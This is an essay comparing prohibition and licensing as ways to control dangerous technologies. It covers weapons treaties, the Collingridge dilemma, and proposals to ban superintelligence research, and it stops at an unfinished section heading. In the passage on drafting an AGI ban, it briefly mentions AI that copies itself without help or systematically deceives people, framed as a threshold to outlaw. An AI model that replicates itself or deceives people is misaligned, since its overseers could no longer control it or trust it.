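# Banning or regulating dangerous technologies, and whether law can stop dangerous expertise from accumulating

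## Bans, licences and the problem of expertise

Governments use law to control technologies that could cause mass harm. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are the longest-running cases. Since the 1970s the debate has expanded to include genetic engineering, experiments that could make viruses more dangerous and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Governments can either ban a technology or license it to people who meet certain conditions and accept inspections.

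Some people favour bans, including the computer scientist Bill Joy, who called in 2000 for scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Those who favour licensing want to keep the benefits while controlling the risks. Others doubt that either approach can work, because a weapon ultimately depends on what people know and can do, and knowledge spreads in ways that no regulator can monitor. The three camps can easily misunderstand one another because the word "ban" covers several different rules.

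### What a rule can cover

A prohibition forbids an activity outright. Licensing and oversight allow the activity only for those who meet set conditions and submit to reporting and inspection. A moratorium is a prohibition that its makers intend to end, on a set date or when some condition is met.

Any of these can apply to the use of a technology, possession of it, the physical inputs it needs, research on it, or publication of the findings.

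The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war. According to *Geneva Protocol*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, it leaves states free to develop, produce and stockpile these weapons and has no means of verifying compliance. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) also reads the ban on use as conditional, because the parties pledge themselves to each other and the agreement lapses if one of them breaks it. A state could therefore lawfully keep gas to use if an enemy used it first.

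A rule on possession can be broken long before anyone is harmed. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 is the model for controlling physical inputs. It bars parties from supplying uranium, plutonium or the special equipment for processing them to any state without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can monitor the material.

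Rules on research have mostly taken the form of moratoria. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and the work paused while experts assessed whether an altered organism might escape and spread. The legal scholar Edward Parson recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the work then resumed under tighter laboratory safety protocols. The United States later stopped funding "gain-of-function" studies, which sought to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among humans or other mammals. A funding pause does not bind private laboratories, though Parson thinks public agencies' decisions considerably influence private researchers too.

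Publication is the last of the five. The United States Atomic Energy Act, for instance, restricts the disclosure of data on the design of nuclear weapons. Such a law applies to the written result, regardless of who did the work or how safely they did it.

### Bans that run on licences

A rule is of little use to a state that cannot verify whether its rivals follow it. The three main weapons regimes differ more in how they verify compliance than in what they forbid.

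The NPT forbids nuclear weapons to every party that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, which the treaty calls safeguards, to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to the sites that states declare.

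The Biological Weapons Convention forbids much the same acts for germs and toxins, and has 189 parties according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. It has no inspectorate, so a state that suspects another of a breach can consult that state or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

All three are prohibitions on paper, but a large part of the first two is licensing. Article II of the NPT bans the bomb, while Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of every party to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article III reconciles the two by allowing civilian work to proceed while the IAEA monitors the material. A country can therefore run reactors and make fuel in full compliance with a treaty meant to keep it from building a weapon.

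The chemical regime has to go further, because most of what it controls is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful uses. The University of Cambridge's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* guidance describes one group of listed chemicals that can serve as weapons or as ingredients for them, but that also have legitimate large-scale industrial uses. Since a flat ban would shut factories, the drafters defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. In the text that the OPCW publishes, toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the definition also requires the types and quantities to be consistent with the claimed purpose.

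Britain combines a ban with licences. Section 19 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* makes it an offence to use, produce or possess the most dangerous listed chemicals, including nerve and blister agents, even for a permitted purpose. Section 20 exempts licence holders. The minister may grant a licence on whatever terms he thinks fit and may later vary or revoke it. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 11 organisations received such licences in 2025 for pharmaceutical, medical or research work, and only two of them could produce the chemicals. The whole country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals. Officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 the OPCW carried out five inspections, two of them at facilities on the site of the defence laboratory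 at Porton Down, and left no issues unresolved.

That licensing system is so strict that it amounts to a ban for nearly everybody, which is a reason to be wary of treating bans and licensing as opposites. Much of the practical disagreement is about which activities should be forbidden and how much a state must disclose to other states about the activities it permits.

Both regimes also rely on physical materials that regulators can measure. A choke point is a scarce physical input that a regulator can track even where it cannot track knowledge. Enriched uranium is the standard example, and the NPT's preamble refers to safeguarding the flow of nuclear material "at certain strategic points". Biological materials are harder to track by quantity because a pathogen can be grown from a tiny sample.

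### Knowledge that can be copied and skill that cannot

Dangerous expertise is the knowledge and practical skill needed to make or use a technology that can cause mass harm. It comes in two forms that behave differently.

Explicit knowledge can be written down and copied, as in a paper, a design or computer code. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from each other, and that is hard or impossible to write down. Baking bread takes both. A recipe lists the ingredients, oven temperature and time, and anyone can photocopy it. But a beginner with a perfect recipe may still bake a bad loaf, because the recipe can't convey how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. Bakers learn that by making mistakes, preferably alongside someone more experienced.

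Explicit and tacit knowledge pose different problems for the law. Explicit knowledge cannot be recalled once it is released, so restrictions on publication have little effect unless they apply beforehand. Tacit knowledge is not held in documents that authorities can seize. It moves with the people who have it, and it may fade when they retire or stop practising. Much of the dispute over whether dangerous expertise accumulates is therefore about how much of making a weapon can be written down and how much must be learned through practice.

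None of the five things a rule can target is expertise itself. A government can slow the learning by punishing people for using a weapon, keeping one, trading its ingredients, running an experiment or publishing the result, but it cannot make a chemist forget what they know. The treaties even promote some of the spread of expertise. Article IV of the NPT commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy, and Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention makes a similar commitment for peaceful biology, according to UNODA's summary. These clauses were part of what states without the weapons got in return for giving them up.

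One possible result is latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. A state can approach it lawfully through civilian work under inspection. The NPT also lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and a state that withdraws keeps whatever its engineers have learned by then.

### The Collingridge dilemma

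Timing makes all of this harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

Collingridge argues that people can avoid the harm a technology will do only if they know about the harm and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily because few people depend on it, but they cannot yet foresee what it will do once millions use it. They therefore have little ground for restricting it, and may not know which restriction would help. Later, he writes in the book, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

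*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design or use, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Generations later everyone knew the damage, but economies had grown up around the car. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Parson puts more weight on politics, arguing that by the time the risks are clear, a technology has attracted groups with an interest in keeping it.

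Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy and inexpensive to correct. Genus and Stirling list related advice from his work, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that rely on specialised infrastructure. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and a developer who cannot predict anything about a technology cannot tell how much to spend on flexibility. Collingridge's remedy therefore requires some of the foresight that he says nobody has. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees, which seems right. The electric car of 1990 was new, but engineers knew far more about its likely effects than anyone in 1908 knew about the effects of the car.

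One response to early ignorance about a technology is to leave it mostly alone. In *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, Gervais (2010) argues that early-stage technologies evolve in ways no regulator can predict, so early rules may miss their target and cut off benefits nobody has yet imagined. He wants regulators to show restraint, but he considers the precautionary principle (roughly, that a lack of full proof is no reason to ignore a serious risk) the best framework for the rules they do make.

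The record since 1980 does not support the strongest form of the dilemma. Parson counts most environmental regulation in rich democracies as a success, because new machines usually cause harm through something old and measurable, such as smoke or a known poison. He also counts civil aviation and the operation of nuclear power plants as successes. Their risks are hard to calculate but are confined to a limited number of facilities under competent operators, and hardly anyone opposes strict control. But Parson lists the diversion of nuclear material to weapons among the most serious unresolved risks. He expects the most trouble from loosely bounded fields that the public groups under one name, including synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Rules in these fields may cover the wrong activities, or researchers may work around them, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

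In most of these successes, people made mistakes, saw the results and adjusted. Millions of dirty cars went on the road before anyone cleaned them up. Parson concedes that such catching up counts as success only if nature can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. That condition fails for a technology whose first serious failure could kill a large part of humanity. Waiting for evidence of harm would then mean waiting for the catastrophe, and Collingridge's advice to prefer small, correctable mistakes would not help, because the mistake that matters would be enormous and irreversible.

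People have already had to decide under those conditions, with no smaller catastrophe to learn from. In 1945 some of the physicists preparing Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, recounts that they judged the chance exceptionally small, wrote that further work on the question was highly desirable, and went ahead. Baum leaves room for taking risks, since refusing a technology has disadvantages too, and a society in desperate trouble may reasonably accept a risk that a comfortable one would refuse.

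The atmosphere did not burn, and later physics explains why, but a good outcome is weak evidence that the decision was sound. Parson makes the same point about the gene-splicing experiments of the 1970s and about particle colliders, which a few experts feared might set off a process that would destroy the planet. In both cases, experts assessed the risks, the work went ahead and nothing terrible happened. He writes that this can be read as responsible management or as taking a perilous step and being lucky.

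## The case for prohibition

In 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. He looked back at the physicists of 1945 and concluded that people should think harder before they build. He asked scientists to give up the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds devices at the scale of molecules.

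### Giving up knowledge

Joy saw two differences between these technologies and older weapons. A bomb explodes once, whereas an engineered germ or a molecular machine might copy itself and spread. Older weapons were also hard to make. Nuclear weapons took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes tended to need large facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to need none of this, so that a small group could cause a catastrophe with knowledge alone, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

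Joy therefore aimed at knowledge itself. When a technology needs no scarce material like uranium, regulators have no supply to restrict, and people can copy ideas freely once they are public. Joy also rejected defences. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones, but Joy feared that it could malfunction and attack living things. He thought the only realistic course was to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

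Joy's model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without asking for anything in return. In his account, the Americans realised that creating such weapons would take an enormous effort but that others could then copy them easily. This reasoning is the most persuasive part of the essay, and it implies that a country may be safer if it abstains from the research, even when its rivals promise nothing. The rivals may still go ahead, as the Soviet Union did with a secret germ-weapons programme.

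Joy admitted that enforcement would be hard. A ban is easiest to verify when forbidden work looks different from permitted work, but companies would be developing these technologies for ordinary commercial reasons. He therefore expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. He did not specify which experiments should stop.

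Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, shared many of his fears but rejected his remedy. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he warns that giving up broad fields would push them underground, where the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have all the expertise. In an interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle likewise said that if relinquishment is 99.99 percent effective, the remaining 0.01 percent will develop the technology.

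### Making research illegal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make a more specific case for banning research. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone. Superintelligence is AI that substantially exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the book's online supplement, they call for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time".

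Unlike Joy, supporters of a ban on superintelligence can name a choke point, which is computing hardware. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that one company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds. The data centres that hold the chips use as much power as small cities and are easy to spot by satellite.

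But chips may not remain a choke point, because algorithmic progress, or improvement in methods, lets developers reach a given capability with less computing. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model. It may have cost around $43,000 to develop originally, but training an equivalent model now costs around $73. If such gains continue, a rule that covers only chips will stop working.

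In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose outlawing research into more efficient algorithms as well. They accept that no law can stop a scientist from thinking in private, and that some researchers might share results through an underground network. But most research depends on salaries, grants, journals and employers, and a ban would take these away. They think a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent" of people and nearly all corporations, though the figure is a guess and they give no evidence for it. Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest.

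*What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, by a writer who posts as tsvibt, argues that even a ban people could evade could have a large effect, because researchers generally want to publish their ideas and have society regard their work as good or at least harmless. A government could also make it a crime to pay someone to build the forbidden kind of AI, which would end ordinary careers in it. tsvibt's comparisons with other laws are mixed, though. Laws against hacking presumably stop many students from changing their grades, but plenty of people still pirate software and films.

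Merkle would reply that deterring 99.9 percent of people is not enough. Suppose that 100,000 people could contribute to a dangerous technology. Deterring 99.9 percent of them leaves 100, and deterring 99.99 percent leaves ten. Whether ten people matter depends on the task. They might finish a job that takes one good idea and a laptop, but they could not secretly build and power a giant data centre.

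Merkle also treats a delay as worthless, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly asking for one. They concede in their supplement that monitoring cannot last forever, but in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they suggest that eighty years might well be enough. They hope people could use that time to learn how to build AI that reliably does what its makers intend. A ban that a few people evade could still provide enough time if those people make slow progress.

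### When the first failure is the last

Nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone, so society must prevent even the first failure of a technology that could cause one. Defenders of prohibition conclude that society should ban the technology, because licensing it means accepting some risk in return for the benefits.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues for prohibition in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the defence think tank RUSI. He writes that physicists had calculated before the Trinity nuclear test that a catastrophe was very unlikely. Leading AI scientists, he says, can offer no comparable reassurance because they see no technical way to control an AI more intelligent than people. In 2025 Browne joined more than 800 other public figures in calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until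 scientists agree it can be done safely and the public consents. This is strictly a moratorium, though its conditions could take a very long time to meet.

Small risks add up when the harm is irreversible. If a licensing system allows a chance *p* of final disaster each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 percent. But the same calculation applies to a ban that people secretly break, so defenders of prohibition still have to show that a ban would leave less risk than licensing.

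A ban also has drawbacks. Kurzweil points to the suffering that new technology could relieve and calls relinquishment "economic suicide". Yudkowsky and Soares agree that societies often regulate too much. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they write that the US drug regulator kills more people by delaying drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. Their ban would leave existing chatbots in place and allow medical AI that stays narrow and under adequate oversight. They don't accept the benefits of superintelligence as a reason to build it, because they expect it to kill the people who would enjoy them.

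That answer requires near certainty about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who accepts those odds could still favour a ban because that risk of extinction is enormous, but they would have to weigh the lost benefits instead of dismissing them.

Some of the benefits lost to a ban could be defences. Kurzweil wants researchers to develop protections against each dangerous technology, and they can hardly do that without studying the danger. Joy replies that building the defences would be as dangerous as the threat, which is plausible for self-copying machines but much less so for vaccines. Leahy and Alfour accept a version of Kurzweil's point. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does. But because chips and current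 AI models have military and scientific uses, they want restrictions on such ingredients to begin only once enough countries have joined an agreement.

### A line that everyone can see

Rivals who distrust each other need a rule whose breach is obvious. A total ban leaves no exceptions to argue about, so it should be easier to keep than a partial one. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, makes this case about poison gas in *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. A rule of "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and in what circumstances, such as whether an army may use it only in defence or only against soldiers.

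The European armies of the Second World War refrained from gassing each other on the battlefield. Schelling thinks each side held back mainly because the other could retaliate, and he gives the Geneva Protocol only a little of the credit, for providing an agreement they could keep if they chose. On his account, a clear line helps rivals coordinate, but they need some other reason to hold back.

Public disapproval could be one such motive, and a whole activity is easier to condemn than a breach of a technical standard. Connor Leahy told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the record on openparliament.ca, that acknowledging the risks of superintelligence is among the first steps towards stigmatising and potentially outlawing it. He described people in the industry bragging at parties about building it. If they became ashamed of it instead, some talented students would choose other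 work, and the police would have fewer offenders to pursue.

Superintelligence differs from gas in that a developer might build it before anyone noticed, whereas soldiers know when an enemy has gassed them. Katalina Hernandez identifies the resulting legal problem in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can. Some proposals define the forbidden AI as whatever could lead to human extinction. A court could not be sure that a system met this definition until the extinction had happened, which would be too late to enforce the ban.

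Hernandez supports a ban and wants its supporters to draft a better one. She would forbid the steps that lead to danger, set exact thresholds for them, and hold developers liable for crossing a threshold regardless of intent. Her examples include an AI that can copy itself without help or systematically deceive people. Without these provisions, she expects companies to follow the wording of the law while defeating its purpose, and to treat fines as a business expense.

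tsvibt is less worried about vague definitions, because criminal courts already judge things that nobody can observe directly. Whether a killing is murder depends partly on what the killer intended. Police could presumably also stop a company that hired nuclear engineers in order to destroy a city, long before it obtained any uranium. Hernandez answers that society survives when a court misjudges a murder case, and might not survive a comparable mistake about AI. She has the better of this exchange if a single violation could be fatal. If the main purpose is to discourage thousands of researchers, a somewhat vague law could still do much of the work.

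Several prohibitionists have moved towards thresholds. *Keep the Future Human* proposes global limits on the computing used to train and run AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares include numerical limits in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, though they call the numbers guesses. They say in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that they are not experts in international law.

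Thresholds avoid the problem Hernandez raised, but they lack some of the simplicity that Schelling valued. Governments can measure computing power before a disaster, but it is only a proxy for danger, because a better algorithm can produce a more dangerous system under the same limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, stop people from improving the algorithms. A threshold also leaves everything below it legal, so officials would still need to inspect permitted work, much as they do under the nuclear and chemical treaties.

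### Lobbyists and apprentices

Once a government licenses a technology, companies hire staff and investors expect profits, so all of them have reason to oppose stricter rules. The government may therefore be unable to ban the technology later, even with good evidence of danger. Browne thinks something like this is happening in AI. He writes that company heads have acknowledged the risk of extinction many times but now prefer to obscure the issue in the hope of avoiding regulation.

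This argument is strongest for a technology that nobody sells yet, but the AI industry already has a large workforce and a lobby, and a ban would have to overcome both. Licensed industries also do not always prevail over regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that it essentially destroyed America's nuclear power industry.

A related argument is that a ban should shrink the supply of experts over time. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, so newcomers need somewhere to practise alongside people who already have it, such as a university or a company operating legally. If the law bars these places from working on a subject, fewer newcomers should learn it and replace the experts who retire.

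Leahy and Alfour describe how skill spreads when the work is legal. American AI companies publish key techniques in research papers, and some of their employees leave to work for Chinese companies or to found new ones abroad. They present this as a threat to American security, but it also supports the case for prohibition. A licence can set conditions for a company, but employees who resign take their skills with them. The same reasoning weakens Kurzweil's warning about outlaws, who would struggle to train successors without open laboratories or paid jobs.

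Exceptions to a ban weaken the argument that it would stop people from training in dangerous skills. If a government allows medical AI and existing chatbots, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the people who run them will keep practising many of the relevant skills. A ban also wouldn't remove what today's researchers know. Some would lose their jobs and might sell their knowledge to anyone who would pay.

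### Governments and holdouts

A ban on research gives the state a reason to watch researchers. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called Joy's proposal unworkable and "ethically appalling". He predicted that it would lead to authoritarian control and still fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it on chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. Their ban would apply to governments too, so no state could build superintelligence for itself. They also argue that enforcement would barely affect ordinary people if it began soon, because leading AI systems still need many specialised chips. Governments would have to monitor ordinary laptops if those ever became powerful enough.

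This answer is good for chips but weaker for research. Inspecting data centres intrudes on few people, because few people own one. But police looking for underground networks of researchers would have to monitor what people write to each other, and an algorithm is far easier to hide than a uranium plant.

Hostile states pose a different problem, because no police force has authority over them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a leader who understood superintelligence would not want to build it, because it would kill the leader too. They point out that North Korea defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because it knows that nobody would win a nuclear war. If a leader remained unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the major powers monitor the country, warn it clearly and, as a last resort, attack. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme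 in June 2025 as a precedent. Miotti mentions milder measures, such as export controls and sanctions.

North Korea is an awkward example for prohibitionists. Fear has so far kept it from using its nuclear weapons, but it still built them, and a ban on superintelligence would have to keep states from building it at all. Miotti's reminder that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945 has the same weakness. Prohibitionists can reply that a state benefits from owning a bomb it never uses, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would endanger its owner as soon as it existed. Governments that believe this would have no motive to cheat, but Miotti concedes that most policymakers do not yet take the danger seriously.

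## The case for licensing and oversight

Licensing requires less agreement among governments than a ban does. They need to agree only that some people should not work with a technology, and that everyone else should work where inspectors can see them. Some supporters of licensing fear these technologies as much as prohibitionists do. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) accepts that engineered germs and self-copying machines could cause an apocalypse, but he calls Joy's plan to give up the research quixotic and wants strict international regulation instead.

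### How a licence works

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous germs and toxins in the United States, is a working example of licensing and oversight. According to its *Report to Congress* (2021), the health and agriculture departments run it together, and two 2002 laws require them to report to Congress every year.

Every licensing system must define what brings someone under its rules. The Federal Select Agent Program oversees anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed germ or toxin that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Officials can check this without guessing at intentions, for example by finding out whether a laboratory's freezer contains the anthrax bacterium.

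*Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* explains that anyone handling this material must register with one of two federal agencies unless an exemption applies, and that those who fail to register can face civil or criminal penalties. Officials also assess whether individuals pose a security risk, and they denied 18 people access in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

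Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the state to the scientist. Normally a scientist may do anything the law does not forbid, and a prosecutor must prove an offence. Under licensing, the scientist must satisfy the regulator before starting, so missing evidence counts against the applicant. This matters most for new technologies, when nobody has much evidence either way. If the standard of proof is certainty that nothing can go wrong, licensing becomes a ban, and if officials accept any completed form, it only records who is doing the work.

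Inspectors then check whether laboratories do what they promised. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It aims to send each laboratory a final report within 30 business days, so staff can fix problems quickly. In 2025 it issued 164 reports, 88 percent of them on time, even though both departments' funding lapsed during the year.

Laboratories must also report their own failures, which lets regulators find weak points before anyone dies. They use *APHIS/CDC Form 3* to tell the two agencies immediately about any theft, loss or release, and a release includes a worker's exposure to a germ. Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs* quotes official figures for 2018, including eight losses and 193 releases. The FBI found no crime behind the losses, and none of the releases made anyone ill.

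The regulator's last resort is to revoke the licence, as British ministers can do to the few organisations allowed to hold nerve agents. Revocation stops the work without a criminal trial, which gives licence holders a strong reason to act on an inspector's complaints.

These controls do not reach people who never apply. Since 2003 federal officials have learned of at least 100 cases in which unregistered facilities held listed germs or toxins, and 127 of the 193 releases in 2018 came from unregistered organisations. Those organisations reported their releases, but the regulator cannot count the ones that did not.

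### Keeping experts in view

In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003) compares three ways to control molecular machines: a ban, a military monopoly, and modest regulation of civilian research.

Reynolds, a law professor, thinks a ban would fail because its scope would be either too narrow or too broad. A ban covering only machines that assemble molecules would leave most of the research that leads to them legal, while a broader one would include chipmaking and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would also have little to look for, because researchers used inexpensive and often homemade microscopes. His main objection, like Merkle's, is that a ban has to be "universal and perfect", because otherwise a few rogue states could finish the work alone.

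Reynolds finds a military monopoly little better. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, some information is secret from the moment anyone discovers it. Reynolds retells how a small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention. Its executives learned that the invention contained a nuclear secret and that they could not legally have access to it until investigators had cleared them. In 1953 a physicist who had left the bomb programme asked officials for a safe for his own calculations, and they realised that he had broken the law by doing them. Reynolds also expects secret programmes to produce more dangerous and less reliable machines, because fewer outsiders can look for faults.

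The remaining option is modest regulation, which he would model on the rules for gene-splicing. After the research pause of the 1970s, the US government turned the scientists' safety guidelines into rules for research funded by the National Institutes of Health. Many companies followed the rules voluntarily, and standard commercial agreements came to require compliance. Officials relaxed the rules as early fears proved exaggerated, and a new industry grew under them.

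Under licensing and oversight, experts stay in known laboratories, with colleagues and funders who would notice something odd, whereas a ban would scatter them. Hughes adds that the main threats come from secret military programmes and groups hidden in closed regimes. In open societies, trade unions and campaigners can investigate a laboratory and raise the alarm.

The gene-splicing record is good evidence about accidents, because the scientists wanted to avoid them too. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, which Reynolds himself considers the real problem with nanotechnology. He proposes letting only licensed, dependable professionals work with the most dangerous kinds. That would help against a thief or a disturbed employee, but not against a group that builds its own laboratory.

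Licensing also lets researchers develop the defences that Kurzweil wanted. Hughes gives the examples of vaccines and detectors for smallpox, anthrax and Ebola, and adds that such research helps against natural epidemics too. Defensive research on a technology with no natural counterpart would not have this second benefit.

### Laws that can change

A law that forbids research has to define it, and legislators often do this badly. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, lawmakers in several American states proposed bans on human cloning whose wording appeared to make it a crime to have identical twins. In 2004 a California county banned genetically modified organisms in an ordinance that described DNA as a protein.

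Mistakes written into law can last for decades. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, believing that such substances were rare. Scientists later suspected that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the law, and Congress did not until 1996. A licensing agency with more discretion could have corrected the error much sooner.

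Like Gervais, critics of bans on science worry about losing benefits that nobody can foresee. Few people in the 1960s expected that work on certain bacterial enzymes would give biologists their basic tool for cutting and splicing DNA. Scientists can also move abroad to escape restrictions, as some stem-cell researchers did, and countries struggle to agree on shared rules that would prevent this. At the United Nations, every country that stated a position opposed cloning babies, but the attempt at a global ban stalled because they disagreed about cloning embryos for medicine.

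Unpredictability is also a problem for licensing. Hughes mentions Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead created a mousepox that killed all the mice. A licensing officer would probably have approved their application.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies because information is scarce at first and the technology keeps changing. Regulators would review their rules periodically and revise them as they learned more.

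It also says that when a new technology carries a small chance of an extreme outcome, regulators should specify that outcome and work through scenarios in advance, because they cannot wait for data. Since people react to rules, for instance by circumventing them, it says governments should prepare to cope with some harm as well as try to prevent it.

Licences suit this approach because an agency can often change their conditions without a new law, but this also makes the conditions easy to loosen. The gene-splicing rules mostly became looser for good scientific reasons, but politics can also loosen rules. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes the fight over revising the European Union's AI Act under American pressure, and observes that some rules change with the political climate.

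### Learning before committing

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses an economic model to work out when caution is worthwhile. In the model, each sector of the economy, such as schools or banks, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and they will suffer more damage the more capable the technology has become.

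In a simple version, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch only when

*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* [ *Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>) ].

The left side is what the sector gains now, the new technology's output (*Q*<sub>N</sub>) minus the old one's (*Q*<sub>O</sub>). The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. It multiplies the probability that a disaster is coming at all (*μ*), the yearly rate at which it would then arrive (*λ*) and the chance that the sector cannot switch back (*η*). The bracket holds the loss from being stuck, which is everything the old technology would have produced plus continuing damage of *δ* times the new technology's output. The growth rates *g* and the discount rate *ρ* convert those future losses into today's terms.

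If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, and so would the right side. Each sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one, and drop it if disaster struck. In this model, the only reason for caution is that sectors may be unable to switch back.

Waiting helps because each year without a disaster is weak evidence that the technology has no hidden flaw. Suppose the chance of a flaw starts at 20 percent, and a flaw would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, the chance of a flaw has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. As it falls, more sectors pass the test, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later.

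Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50 percent chance of getting stuck with the new technology. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. The better technology should be introduced more slowly in this case because its misuse does more damage, and because a short delay matters little when the long-run gains are so large. When the possible damage is small, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. These timelines depend on rough assumptions and are not forecasts.

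Companies left alone would adopt the technology too fast, since they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Spreading disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media company. A tax designed for each sector could correct both problems, but the government would need detailed knowledge of each sector's risks. A cruder option is what the economists call a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bars high-risk ones until it has a safer record.

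Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports adopting a technology slowly, but it does not support the common argument that licensing helps regulators learn from the uses they license. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might in reality teach people more, or increase the risk.

### Paying for harm afterwards

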